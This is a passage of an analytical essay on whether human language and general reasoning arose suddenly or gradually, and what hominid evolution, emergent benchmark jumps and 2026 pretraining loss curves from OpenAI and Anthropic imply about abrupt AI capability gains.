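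A rule of grammar could be useful before it was complete. Suppose a speaker says only the words for "wolf", "dog" and "chase". A listener with no other clues has a 50% chance of guessing correctly which animal chased the other. If speakers name the chaser first 75% of the time, a listener who assumes this order will be right 75% of the time. Selection could therefore favour people who picked up the habit, long before anyone always followed it. Case endings or agreement could later remove some of the remaining doubt.

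The linguist Ljiljana Progovac describes another kind of intermediate grammar. In *Minimalism in the Light of Biology* (2019), she argues that Merge bundles three properties that can exist separately: joining items in pairs, applying the rule to its own output, and moving words such as "what" to a new position. She also argues that every sentence is built on a small clause, which is a subject combined with something said about it. English still uses small clauses on their own, as in "Problem solved". A grammar could consist of such pairs without allowing one pair inside another. Such a grammar would be a reasonable candidate for half of Merge.

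Pidgins show that a simpler code can be useful, but not that a creature without Merge could learn and interpret one, because everyone who speaks a pidgin has a modern brain and may use its grammatical abilities to fill in what the words leave out. The wolf example avoids this problem, since guessing who did what from the order of two names needs no hierarchy.

### The dispute over half-Merge

The two sides confronted each other most directly in *PLoS Biology* in November 2019. Martins and Boeckx called inferring a single mutation from the simplicity of Merge the "no half-Merge fallacy". They based their objection on the vision scientist David Marr's three levels for describing a mental ability: what the system does (computational), the procedure it uses (algorithmic), and the brain tissue and genes that carry it out (implementational). Merge is a description at the computational level, but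 mutations and rewiring belong to the implementational level, where an operation with one computational step can need many parts.

They pointed out that the same reasoning would imply that walking on two legs came from a single mutation, because half-bipedalism is hard to imagine. They also knew of no case in which a single mutation had produced a new behaviour.

Martins and Boeckx then accepted, for the sake of argument, Berwick and Chomsky's method of inferring evolutionary steps from a formal description, and still found at least two steps. In "the cat the dog chased escaped", the link between "dog" and "chased" sits inside the link between "cat" and "escaped". In the Swiss German for "we helped Hans paint the house", the links between nouns and verbs cross. Crossed links take more memory to process than nested ones. Martins and Boeckx suggested that external Merge came first and made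 nested links possible, and that internal Merge came later and allowed crossed ones.

Berwick and Chomsky (2019) rejected this scenario in *All or nothing*. They argued that internal Merge also produces nested links, even in a question as simple as "where are you going". The hierarchy of grammars that Martins and Boeckx relied on classifies strings of symbols in a fixed order, whereas Merge builds sets with no order. Berwick and Chomsky also argued that external and internal Merge are each more complicated than Merge itself, because each adds a condition about whether one item must lie inside the other. If these two had evolved first, there would therefore be extra steps before Merge, and the step that produces Merge would still be needed.

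These are good objections to the two-step scenario, but in the same reply Berwick and Chomsky concede that an operation's formal simplicity need not match the number of evolutionary steps behind it, and say they never claimed otherwise. They also agree that many steps preceded Merge. Their remaining claim is that a single last step is the simplest hypothesis about Merge itself.

How simply an operation can be defined is a weak guide to whether it evolved in one step, because a limited version can be easier to build than an unlimited one. A pocket calculator with an eight-digit display adds only numbers that fit on the display. Stating that limit makes the definition longer, but the limited calculator takes less memory to build. Similarly, an early brain might have combined words into pairs but seldom managed to hold a pair in memory while combining it with something else. It would have needed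 no extra mechanism to enforce this limit.

Merge can also be all-or-nothing as an operation while its reliability changes gradually. As with the multi-step problems described earlier, each small gain in the reliability of a single application helps, and together these gains can make long sentences common when they were once almost impossible. Berwick and Chomsky could reply that reliability concerns the use of Merge and not Merge itself. But selection can act only on what people manage to do, so reliability is what matters for how the ability evolved.

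### One large mutation against many small ones

The argument from time depends on one mutation being more likely than several within a short period, which population geneticists can check by calculation. de Boer, Thompson and colleagues, including Boeckx, did so in *Evolutionary Dynamics Do Not Motivate a Single-Mutant Theory of Human Language* (2020), granting Berwick and Chomsky's assumptions. They allowed about 100,000 years and a breeding population of at most 10,000 to 15,000 people. They assumed that one copy of the mutation gave a person the full benefit. They also assumed that the benefit did not depend on how many others had the mutation, because Berwick and Chomsky think that Merge first helped people to think rather than to communicate.

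The calculation has two parts. The first is the chance that a mutation, once it exists, spreads to everyone instead of dying out. If a carrier has on average 1 + s times as many offspring as other people, this chance in a reasonably large population is about

1 − e^(−2s/(2+s)).

The second part is how often a mutation with such a large benefit occurs. If organisms are already well adapted, the benefits of helpful mutations follow an exponential distribution, by a standard result from the statistics of extreme values. Data on viruses suggested an average benefit of between 1/53 and 1/37. De Boer and colleagues used 1/30 to avoid an unfair bias against large mutations. The share of helpful mutations with a benefit of at least s is then e^(−30s).

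| Extra offspring | Helpful mutations at least this large | Chance that one of this size spreads to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 74% | 1% |
| 10% | 5% | 9% |
| 30% | 1 in 8,100 | 23% |
| 100% | 1 in 11 trillion | 49% |

A mutation that doubles the number of offspring is about five times as likely to spread as one that increases it by 10%, but more than 500 billion times as rare. Small mutations take longer to spread, but several can spread at the same time, and if one dies out, a similar one will probably occur later.

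De Boer and colleagues then simulated a population of 1,500 that accumulated successful mutations until their benefits added up to 100%. Under these assumptions, the average successful mutation contributes about 6.5%, so reaching 100% takes about 16. Almost every simulated history included at least one mutation with a benefit between 10% and 40%. The most likely route is therefore a moderate number of steps, some of them large.

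The figure of one in 11 trillion is very uncertain because it extrapolates from a small set of virus mutations to a benefit much larger than is typical, and it depends heavily on the assumed average benefit. If that average were 1/10 instead of 1/30, one helpful mutation in 22,000 would double the number of offspring. Large jumps can also be more common when earlier evolution has prepared for them. In the experiment by Lenski and colleagues, for example, programs gained the most highly rewarded function through a final step of only one or two mutations.

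The model also assumes that the small steps exist and that each brings some benefit. If half of Merge were useless, there would be no mutations with a 5% or 10% benefit to accumulate. The calculation therefore counters the argument that there was too little time for gradual evolution, but countering the argument that Merge is indivisible requires evidence of useful intermediate forms.

Gradualists also face a problem if language evolved for communication, because the first person with a new grammatical ability had few people to use it with. De Boer and colleagues found that a mutation whose benefit grows with the number of carriers is far less likely to spread, because it must first become common by chance. The problem is smaller if listeners can partly understand a new construction without having the mutation, as in the wolf example.

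### How old is the capacity for language?

More recent genetic work makes the date of 80,000 years ago look too late. Miyagawa, DeSalle and colleagues (2025), in *Linguistic capacity was present in the Homo sapiens population*, collected 15 studies of when the human population first divided, with one branch leading to the Khoisan peoples of southern Africa. The studies' ranges run from 53,000 to 210,000 years ago, but the median is about 135,000. All the descendants on both sides have language, and their languages are built in similar ways, so Miyagawa and colleagues infer that the capacity for language existed before the split.

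This gives only a latest date for the capacity, which could be much older. Even that date depends on how separate the populations stayed. If one migrant brought a mutation as advantageous as the one in the last row of the table, the mutation would have about a 49% chance of spreading through the new population. A few such migrants would make its spread very likely. A mutation that arose after the split could therefore have reached everyone, and more easily the more advantageous it was.

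The anthropologist Ian Tattersall co-wrote both the paper by Miyagawa and colleagues and the 2014 essay. Miyagawa and colleagues still think language triggered modern behaviour, which they say became routine only after about 100,000 years ago. But a gap of at least 35,000 years between the capacity for language and its visible effects makes beads and engravings a poor guide to when the capacity arose. The gap also removes much of the time constraint that favoured a single-mutation explanation.

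*On the antiquity of language* (Dediu and Levinson, 2013) puts language much further back. It argues from fossils, genes and archaeology that something like modern speech and language existed about half a million years ago, in the common ancestors of modern humans and Neanderthals. Bolhuis and colleagues had some of the same evidence and were not convinced, because the ability to make speech sounds does not prove that anyone used them in sentences.

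In *Ancient regulatory evolution shapes individual language abilities in present-day humans*, Casten, Koomar and colleagues (2026) studied parts of the genome that changed quickly after our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees, about 6 million years ago, but before they separated from those of Neanderthals, about 600,000 years ago. These regions make up less than 0.1% of the genome. By adding 1,763 genetic variants from these regions to their analysis, the researchers could account for 7.7% of the differences in sentence repetition among 350 children, up from 3.7%. The variants showed no clear association with nonverbal intelligence. In larger groups, with more than 100,000 people in total, the variants had weaker associations with other verbal abilities.

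Many small genetic differences therefore affect how well people use language, and some of the relevant regions are very old. However, this method can detect only variants that differ between people. If everyone alive carried the same mutation for Merge, it would not appear in the results, because it would not explain any of the differences between children.

### Several capacities and the link between them

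Arnon, Carmel and colleagues give a broader gradualist account in *What enables human language?* (*Science*, November 2025). They describe language as a combination of capacities with separate histories, including learning new sounds, organising signals into structures and wanting to share information. They consider single-mutation explanations untenable in modern biology.

One of their examples is FOXP2, a gene identified in a family with an inherited speech disorder. Many vertebrates have a version of it, and young zebra finches learn their songs poorly when experimenters reduce its activity in part of the brain. Two changes in the human protein date from between 6 million and 600,000 years ago. Evolution evidently reused this old gene for speech. But damage to FOXP2 mainly disturbs the sequencing of mouth and face movements, and Berwick and Chomsky regard speech as separate from Merge,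 which they consider the core of language. The gene's history is good evidence that speech evolved in steps, but much weaker evidence about whether Merge did.

Culture is a greater challenge to the single-step account, because it can produce structure that no mutation specified. Arnon and colleagues point out that no child develops a full language alone. New sign languages and languages invented in laboratory experiments become more systematic as people use them and pass them on. In mathematical models, repeated learning turns a weak preference in each learner into a strong regularity across the population. A rule that every language follows therefore does not have to come from an equally strict rule in the genes.

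*Cross-modular integration and the missing mechanism in biocultural accounts of language* (September 2026) objects that listing the capacities behind language doesn't explain how they came to work together. Speakers refer to absent things, keep track of them over long conversations and fit their intentions into grammatical sentences at the same time. Songbirds learn sounds and many primates have rich social lives, yet neither group has language. A gradualist account therefore needs to explain how the coordination between these capacities evolved, as well as where the capacities came from.

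Evolution may have connected words to an older ability to build hierarchies. Jackendoff and Pinker note that recursion also occurs in visual cognition, which can represent an object as parts made of smaller parts, such as a hand with jointed fingers. They conclude that recursion can't be the only development behind human language. If the ability existed before language, a fairly small change could have made it available for words and had large effects. This change would be close to the rewiring Chomsky describes, but it would have depended on many earlier steps, as his critics say.

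The evidence therefore favours many steps for language as a whole, but leaves open whether one late step mattered far more than the others. It gives little reason to think any such step was a single mutation. Martins and Boeckx note that geneticists can now list the changes that became universal in modern humans but not in their archaic relatives. If a recent mutation produced Merge, it should be on that list, but de Boer and colleagues report that nobody has tied any of the listed changes specifically to language.

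## What the evolution of hominid cognition shows about sudden generality

Unlike chimpanzees, people use language, farm, prove theorems and build aircraft, although the two lineages split only several million years ago and their brains have much the same layout. Writers who expect general reasoning to appear suddenly in AI often treat this contrast as their best evidence.

### From apes to Moon landings

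The inference starts from a modest change in hominid anatomy that, over a short stretch of evolutionary time, led to a vast difference in achievement, much of it in fields where no ancestor ever competed. Evolving a separate skill for each field would have taken far longer, so evolution must have completed something general, and done so late. In a passage that Steven Byrnes reprints in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Yudkowsky writes that hominids, "once they finally started to generalize", extended their capabilities to Moon landings. Soares adds that this did not take "many generations of killing off the least-successful rocket engineers".

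Yudkowsky (2013) argues in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that better algorithms account for most of the difference in ability between humans and chimpanzees, even though human brains are about four times the size. Evolution can enlarge an organ quickly, so if a bigger ape brain had been enough, humans would probably have appeared much sooner. He argues that human brains still look like "scaled-up chimpanzee brains" because even intense selection can't build a deep new mechanism quickly. If mutation B helps only those who carry mutation A, then A must become common before selection favours B, and a mutation that needs both must wait longer still.

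This reasoning supports a small late change, but it counts against a core whose parts were all new and useless until the last one arrived. Each layer had to spread through the population before the next could build on it, so each was probably useful on its own. This fits the version of the argument in which one last connection joins parts that already served other functions, as happened among the self-copying programs of Lenski and colleagues.

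The time available was also longer than it sounds. A mutation that raises fitness by a fraction s takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations to spread through a population of N. In Yudkowsky's example, a mutation with a 3% advantage spreads through 500,000 individuals in 875 generations. Seven million years contain about 280,000 generations of 25 years, which is enough for 320 such mutations to spread one after another, and for many more if some spread at the same time.

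Yudkowsky thinks the fossil record shows a straight or slightly steepening line. He credits humans with "significantly more generally applicable intelligence" than chimpanzees, not with general intelligence as such, and he doubts that a species as young as ours is already most of the way over any threshold. His argument requires only that modest improvements to a brain bring large returns.

### What skulls and tools record

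The earliest hominins had brains of around 350 ml, and *Homo sapiens* reached an average of 1,499 ml late in the Stone Age, according to *Endocranial volumes and human evolution*. Brain size roughly quadrupled in seven million years, but researchers disagree about how steady the growth was.

The largest data set, with 285 cranial capacities, comes from *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization* (Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024). The team ran each analysis 1,000 times, varying the family tree, the ages of the fossils and the estimated body weights. Relative to body size, brains grew over time within species, and they grew faster in later species. The splitting of one species into two did not help predict brain size. This counts against the view that brains grew in brief bursts separated by long pauses.

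Pauses do appear when the fossils are arranged differently. *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size* (Gingerich, 2022) groups 233 specimens by age into 100,000-year intervals, without dividing them by species or adjusting for body size. It reports little change from 3.2 to 2.0 million years ago, growth until 1.5 million, another pause until 0.7 million, and then growth again. Even so, the shorter of the two growth phases lasted half a million years, or 20,000 generations.

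Brain volume is an imperfect guide to what a brain can do. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* describes *Homo floresiensis*, which had a brain of about 430 ml and made sophisticated tools. *Homo naledi*, with a brain of 465 to 610 ml, lived at the same time as Neanderthals, and some researchers believe it deliberately deposited its dead. A small change in wiring might also leave skull size unchanged. The skulls are therefore good evidence against a sudden jump in hardware, but they can't rule out the sudden completion of an algorithm.

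Tools and ornaments bear more directly on behaviour. According to *Expanding the causal menu*, most archaeologists once placed a sudden "revolution" in Europe about 50,000 years ago. Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks challenged that view in 2000 by pointing to older African finds. In *Reconsidering the link between past material culture and cognition*, Stibbard-Hawkes (2025) gives dates for the supposed signs of modern behaviour that span more than 400,000 years.

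| Find | Place | Approximate age in years |
|---|---|---|
| Wooden structure with joints | Zambia | 476,000 |
| Tools fixed to handles | Africa | At least 280,000, perhaps 500,000 |
| Use of ochre pigment | Kenya | 295,000 |
| Pierced shell beads | North Africa | 142,000 |
| Pierced shell beads | Southern Africa | 70,000–80,000 |
| Picture of a wild pig | Sulawesi | 45,500 |

The oldest of these finds predates *Homo sapiens*. The later ones do not show steady progress either. *The revolution that still isn't* (Scerri and Will, 2023) reviews the African evidence and finds that innovations appeared at different times in different regions and lasted for different lengths of time, with long periods in which nothing accumulated. Scerri and Will find no threshold at which a complete modern "package" appears. They argue that population size and contact between groups played a key role in this pattern,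 and see no direct link to a simple change in the brain.

*The Minimalist Program and the Origin of Language* nevertheless places a real break about 100,000 years ago. Before then, it argues, each new technology was followed by a standstill of hundreds of thousands of years or more, whereas afterwards changes began to accumulate. People with modern anatomy had already existed for a long time, so something else must have triggered the break.

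### The capacity and its products

The dates for language suggest that an ability can exist long before it leaves any trace. Stibbard-Hawkes examined lists of 256 kinds of artefact from three African foraging peoples, the Hadza, the Mbuti and the G//ana. All three have complex languages, rituals and music. But few of their artefacts contain durable parts once traded materials are excluded, so an archaeologist in the far future would find little evidence of symbolic behaviour.

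Products can also multiply without any change in the brain. If a skill passes from one person to the next with probability p and disappears at the first failure, the chain lasts 1/(1 − p) people on average. Raising p from 0.50 to 0.55 lengthens it from 2 people to 2.2, but raising p from 0.90 to 0.95 lengthens it from 10 to 20. Steady improvement in copying thus has a growing effect on how long knowledge survives, and therefore on how much people can add to it.

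The number of learners matters as well. If each expert has two pupils and each pupil succeeds 45% of the time, every expert leaves 0.9 successors on average, and 1,000 experts dwindle to about 5 in fifty generations. At a success rate of 55%, each leaves 1.1 successors, and the 1,000 become about 117,000. With a third pupil per expert, the skill would have survived even at 45%. So a larger or better-connected population could start to accumulate knowledge without any change in its members' brains, and could lose that knowledge again if it broke up. This would explain the patchy African record better than a single upgrade to the brain, which should have had effects wherever the upgraded people went.

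The Moon landings are therefore mainly evidence about accumulated knowledge. People 100,000 years ago had brains much like ours but no rockets. But individual ability also mattered. Yudkowsky considers the reply that chimpanzees who could transfer skills directly from brain to brain would probably never understand linear algebra, even in a million years. If rocketry needs both able individuals and inherited knowledge, we can't infer from the gap in achievement how large the gap in individual ability is, or how quickly that gap opened.

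### What evolution was selecting for

Christiano accepts that human abilities may have risen quickly, but he attributes the speed to a change in what evolution selected for. In a passage quoted at length in Richard Ngo's *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, he argues that chimpanzees are not mainly selected for making tools, doing science or building up culture. Simple changes might have made them much better at all three, but selection did not favour those changes because they brought an individual little benefit at the time. Once circumstances changed and these abilities became more beneficial, evolution could improve them rapidly.

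On this account, a trait tends to improve smoothly when an optimiser is targeting it, but can improve suddenly otherwise. Because AI developers work on usefulness all the time, this supports Christiano's view that it will rise smoothly.

Ngo, who also writes about AI risk, finds this argument plausible but far from fully convincing. He gives a 50% chance that simple changes would have made other animals much better at accumulating culture, and only a 30% chance that people will keep pursuing every simple and powerful improvement to their AI systems.

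| Main reason other species lack advanced culture | Ngo's credence |
|---|---|
| Selection did not favour it directly | 45% |
| It is not very useful without better general and social skills | 40% |
| It is too complex for them to acquire | 15% |

Christiano's argument depends on the first reason, that culture benefits the group more than the individual. If the second reason is correct, culture becomes valuable abruptly as other skills improve, and the jump would still have happened if an optimiser had aimed at culture from the start. The arithmetic of copying gives the second reason some support. Ngo challenges the first by observing that animals have evolved other kinds of altruism, often starting among relatives, so the imbalance between group and individual benefit need not have been a permanent obstacle.

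Researchers can also overlook good ideas. Ngo's example is the long neglect of neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's book *Perceptrons*. If an overlooked idea surfaces only when computing power has become abundant, it may produce a larger jump than it would have earlier. One reader of his post replied that the optimiser's skill does not matter, because even clumsy developers should see usefulness rise continuously if they judge their systems by it.

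That answer works better for published models than for what happens within a training run. Christiano remarks in passing that gradient descent often switches from not selecting for an ability to selecting for it, although the field as a whole does not. Nobody can score general reasoning directly in training, and Ngo suspects that developers will train on whatever is easy to measure and hope that the results carry over. A component that doesn't reduce the loss until others are in place would be under little selection pressure, much as culture was among chimpanzees. Christiano's argument is therefore a good reason to doubt that general reasoning will appear suddenly between releases, but it leaves open whether general reasoning could appear suddenly in the weights.

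### A bottleneck between generations

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, thinks the human case has a specific cause that AI training lacks. In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, he points out that an animal learns throughout its life, but nearly all of that learning is lost when it dies because its offspring inherit only its genes. Culture let humans pass on part of what they had learned, so the results of this fast learning could build up across generations.

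By Pope's rough estimate, a brain that updates itself twice a second makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while the genome gets one. He calculates that if just one part in 10,000 of what people learn survives through culture, culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution.

AI developers put most of their computing power into a single long run, instead of doing a billion steps of learning, deleting the result and then changing the design by one step. They usually train a new model from scratch, but avoiding this would gain them little because each leading model uses far more computing power than the last. If each used ten times as much as its predecessor, all the earlier models together would have used only 11% as much as the newest one, so there is no unused reserve close to 100,000 to one.

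The mechanism is convincing, but the claimed 100,000-fold speedup over evolution is not. At that rate, 10,000 years of culture would match a billion years of biological change, yet the African record contains periods much longer than 10,000 years in which little accumulated. Half a second of learning in a brain is also hardly comparable to a generation of selection across a species. Culture evidently began by passing on very little, and became powerful as copying improved and populations grew.

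Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training. He prefers to compare training with what a person learns in a lifetime, and evolution with, at most, an automated search over a handful of design settings. But he thinks Pope explains only part of human progress, because Pope concentrates on how people share ideas. Progress also needs people to produce ideas, pick out the good ones, and build on them. People can judge whether an idea makes sense even in fields such as law or philosophy, where there is no answer key, and their judgement improves with practice.

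Byrnes keeps this part of the analogy. A system that could do all of these things in any field would go well beyond its training data, and its discoveries would keep putting it in situations its designers had not foreseen, as inventions did for humans. He compares the designers to a demigod who made people 100,000 years ago and returns today to find contraception and video games. But he expects AI to get there more gradually than in a single training run, perhaps over a couple of years. Pope allows that progress could become very fast if AI systems improve AI research or gather their own training data, neither of which depends on a core that forms all at once.

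### Why reasoning and culture came together

An obvious objection to the cultural explanation is that the species that gained the ability to pass on knowledge is also the one that can reason about almost anything. This seems a strange coincidence if passing on knowledge was the decisive change, but a general core would explain both abilities.

Copying and reasoning may be closely related abilities. The physicist David Deutsch has argued that copying another person's behaviour requires working out what that person is trying to do, because the movements alone don't reveal which of them matter. If he is right, selection for faithful copying would also improve reasoning.

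Reasoning ability and inherited knowledge could also have strengthened each other. A better reasoner gets more out of inherited knowledge, and having more knowledge to draw on makes it more worthwhile to reason well. Small gains in either would then speed up gains in the other, and both would appear to rise rapidly together. Püschel and colleagues consider the faster growth of later hominin brains consistent with this kind of feedback, involving social life, culture, technology or language.

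Tests on young children suggest that humans surpass other apes in social learning before they do so in reasoning about the physical world. In 2007, Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same set of tasks to chimpanzees, orangutans and two-and-a-half-year-old children. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on physical tasks, such as finding hidden objects and comparing quantities, but much better on social ones, such as learning a solution by watching someone else. We would expect this result if humans start life with an advantage in learning from others and owe much of their later reasoning to what they learn. The result is weaker evidence about adults, because a general ability that matures at age five would not show up in toddlers.

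*The origins of human cumulative culture* reports that chimpanzees also have traditions and occasionally teach, but that nobody has found them developing tools of more than three parts over generations. They seem to have a weak form of the ability that proved powerful in humans, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a partial version is worthless.

### How much one lineage can show

Chimpanzees and humans have been evolving separately for the same length of time since their lineages split, so a living chimpanzee doesn't represent an earlier stage of human evolution. The intermediates were hominins that are now extinct, and *Homo sapiens* had replaced the last of its competitors in the Old World by about 40,000 years ago. If *Homo erectus* and the Neanderthals were still alive, the gap between apes and people would look much more like a series of steps.

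Yudkowsky draws the opposite lesson from the lack of rivals. He argues that if brains got harder and harder to improve, other species should have nearly caught up with humans, yet humans alone dominate. But a species that displaces its closest competitors ends up without rivals even if its lead was small.

Selection effects might also distort the evidence, since only planets where intelligence evolved have anyone to study the question. Following the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky compares evolution to many burglars who each have five hours to pick five locks, any of which would normally take longer than that. Among the few who succeed, the hard locks and the very hard ones take about equally long on average. Extremely unlikely steps should therefore be spread fairly evenly over the history of life, and the few million years from *Australopithecus* to *Homo sapiens* are too short to be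 a plausible gap between two of them. That transition was probably not extremely unlikely, but it could have consisted of one decisive change or three hundred small ones.

Nobody can rerun hominid evolution with a step removed, as Lenski and colleagues did with their programs, so we can't tell which features of this history would be common to every route to general reasoning.

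## Jumps in test scores and jumps between model releases

A graph of AI progress can rise sharply for three reasons. The scoring method may make steady improvement look like a jump. The graph may include only a few published models, leaving out what happened between them. Or progress may really have sped up. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both published figures that help distinguish these cases, but neither company's figures show what happened within a training run.

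### Scores that require every step to be right

Suppose a task has 20 steps and a single mistake ruins it. The table shows how often a model succeeds at different levels of accuracy per step, with a 100-step task for comparison.

| Accuracy per step | 20-step tasks solved | 100-step tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1% | 2 in 10 billion |
| 0.95 | 36% | 0.6% |
| 0.99 | 82% | 37% |

Models tested on 20-step tasks go from almost always failing to usually succeeding as accuracy per step rises from 0.80 to 0.99. On 100-step tasks, they almost always fail until accuracy per step passes 0.95. Small tests exaggerate the jump, since a model that solves 0.5% of problems has a 61% chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 problems.

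*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected tasks on which small models scored near chance and models above a certain size did much better. It called these abilities emergent because nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the smaller models. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) replied that most of the examples came from tests with all-or-nothing scoring. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how close each answer came to the correct one, the jump in scores became a fairly smooth rise.

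Schaeffer and colleagues were probably right about many of the examples, but scoring can't explain every jump. BERT's loss, which is a graded score, fell abruptly when the model learned to attend to grammatical relations. Schaeffer and colleagues also compared finished models of different sizes, so their results don't show how any one model learned arithmetic.

Size is a poor guide to a model's ability. LLaMA-13B, with 13 billion weights, could outperform GPT-3, with 175 billion, after training with less computing power. Du and colleagues (2024) compared models by pretraining loss instead. They trained models of several sizes and tested checkpoints throughout each run. Models with the same loss did about equally well, whatever their size. On some of the harder tests, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell below about 2.2, then began to rise. The threshold remained when they used continuous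 scores, which depend on how much probability a model assigns to the right answer.

A threshold of this kind need not produce a sudden jump, because a score can start to rise at a loss of 2.2 and then climb slowly. The loss also falls more slowly as training goes on, so a narrow range of losses can take up a large part of a run.

In later experiments by Baherwani and colleagues, models of the same size reached similar losses, but some had skills that others lacked. A loss threshold therefore seems more reliable for a broad test, which averages over many skills, than for a single skill.

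### Published models come from separate runs

A training run produces many thousands of versions of a model, and a company usually publishes only the last, after post-training it with reinforcement learning and other adjustments that follow pretraining. The next published model usually comes from a new run that starts from random weights and uses different data, methods and model size.

Patel and Han (2026) measured two of these differences in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They combined each year's publicly known training recipe, from 2019 to 2025, with each year's public text collections. At the largest scale they tried, better data cut the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of 12, and better recipes by a factor of 3.7. Their models were small and their tests fairly easy, but the result shows that a gap between two releases can have several causes.

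A gap between two models' scores doesn't show whether either model improved gradually or suddenly during training. Suppose one model solves 20% of a set of problems and its successor solves 60%. The successor may have climbed to 60% at an even pace, or it may have stayed at zero for nine-tenths of its training run and then jumped. Scores that rise smoothly from release to release don't show this either, because each model could have jumped suddenly to a score slightly higher than its predecessor's.

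The size of the gap also depends on which models a company publishes. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Anthropic's figures, gives scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. Claude Fable 5.2, the best model Anthropic had published by November 2026, scored 179.4. Three unpublished models scored 175.8 in August, 181.8 in September and 186.3 in November. If Anthropic published the November model next, customers would see a rise of 6.9 points, while its staff, who already had the September model, would see a rise of 4.5.

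### OpenAI's loss figures

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's pretraining losses in November 2026 as part of a proposal to limit training by loss. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports log-perplexity, which is another name for the loss (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). OpenAI measured it on a fixed set of its own code that it had kept out of training.

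The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's best published model. These values correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct next token. The models differ enormously in ability despite these small differences. According to 虎嗅网's *留给人类的时间不多了，AI领域2027年或迎来“雪崩式”加速* (2026), a Chinese account of Pachocki's essay, transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity appeared below a loss of about 0.80. OpenAI had been giving its models unsolved mathematical problems for more than a year. When the loss reached about 0.76, solutions began appearing one after another in staff Slack threads.

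OpenAI released a large batch of results in October. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems the model attempted. The model solved 63% of the 372 completely and special cases of another 27%. Of the 372, 42% have complete computer-checked proofs. OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others by the time Leech and colleagues wrote. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

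A modest improvement can produce a flood like this because an open problem is a hard, all-or-nothing test. Suppose a typical proof needs 100 steps. A model that gets each step right 93% of the time will solve about 3 problems out of 4,000, and one that gets each step right 97% of the time will solve about 190. These accuracies are invented, and real proofs don't consist of equally difficult, independent steps. But the example shows that a burst of solutions is weak evidence of a new mechanism. Pachocki's figures also compare one model with another, so they don't show when the ability formed within any training run.

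### Did progress speed up in 2026?

Cotra and Denain (2026) wrote *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* for METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. They fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for the losses of its published models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. A fall from 0.80 to 0.76 would take 22 months at the earlier rate and three months at the later one.

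The factor of seven is uncertain. 机器之心 reports METR's range as roughly 4 to 10 times. OpenAI provided losses for 13 models, and only a few date from after the bend. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI admits its test set is small, and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement, though the blog's author doubts this.

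OpenAI's switch to a new tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, with GPT-4o may also have distorted the curve. If a new tokenizer divides a file into 10% fewer tokens and the model gives the whole file the same probability as before, the loss per token rises from 0.90 to 1.00. If uncorrected, the switch could have hidden some progress in 2024 and made the early part of the curve look too flat, but it wouldn't produce the steep fall in 2026.

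A real bend could also have an ordinary explanation. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong commenter gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that once it fixed the problem, its models benefited almost at once from two years of research and a backlog of unused computing power. This fits the flat stretch before the bend, when loss barely fell in the almost three years from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2. If gw is right, the researchers' progress was steadier than it appears from the published models.

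The Epoch Capabilities Index did not speed up as much. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR researchers have since offered a hypothesis to explain this. They suggest that models differ in how well they use a long series of output tokens, which the loss doesn't measure because it scores one token at a time.

Anthropic responded with its own loss curve in December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed Pachocki's data but argued that loss is a poor basis for limits. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, explains that only the shapes of the two companies' curves can be compared, because the companies use different data and units. The yearly rates below are calculated from the losses that 机器之心 lists.

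| Claude models | Period | Loss | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 to 3.5 Sonnet | March 2023 – June 2024 | 0.313 to 0.279 | 0.027 |
| 3.5 Sonnet to 3.7 Sonnet | June 2024 – February 2025 | 0.279 throughout | 0 |
| 3.7 Sonnet to Mythos Preview | February 2025 – April 2026 | 0.279 to 0.250 | 0.025 |
| Mythos Preview to Fable 5.2 | April – autumn 2026 | 0.250 to 0.237 | 0.02–0.03 |
| Unpublished models | August – November 2026 | 0.238 to 0.225 | 0.052 |

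By these figures, the loss of Anthropic's named models fell about as fast in 2026 as in 2023, although 机器之心 describes the company's curve as turning steeply downwards in 2026. The loss of the unpublished models fell clearly faster, but there are only three of them. So Anthropic's data contain no bend as sharp as OpenAI's, and a sevenfold acceleration isn't a general feature of large language models.

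### Large gains with no change in loss

The pretraining loss can also stay level while ability leaps. The scores below come from Anthropic's version of the index.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

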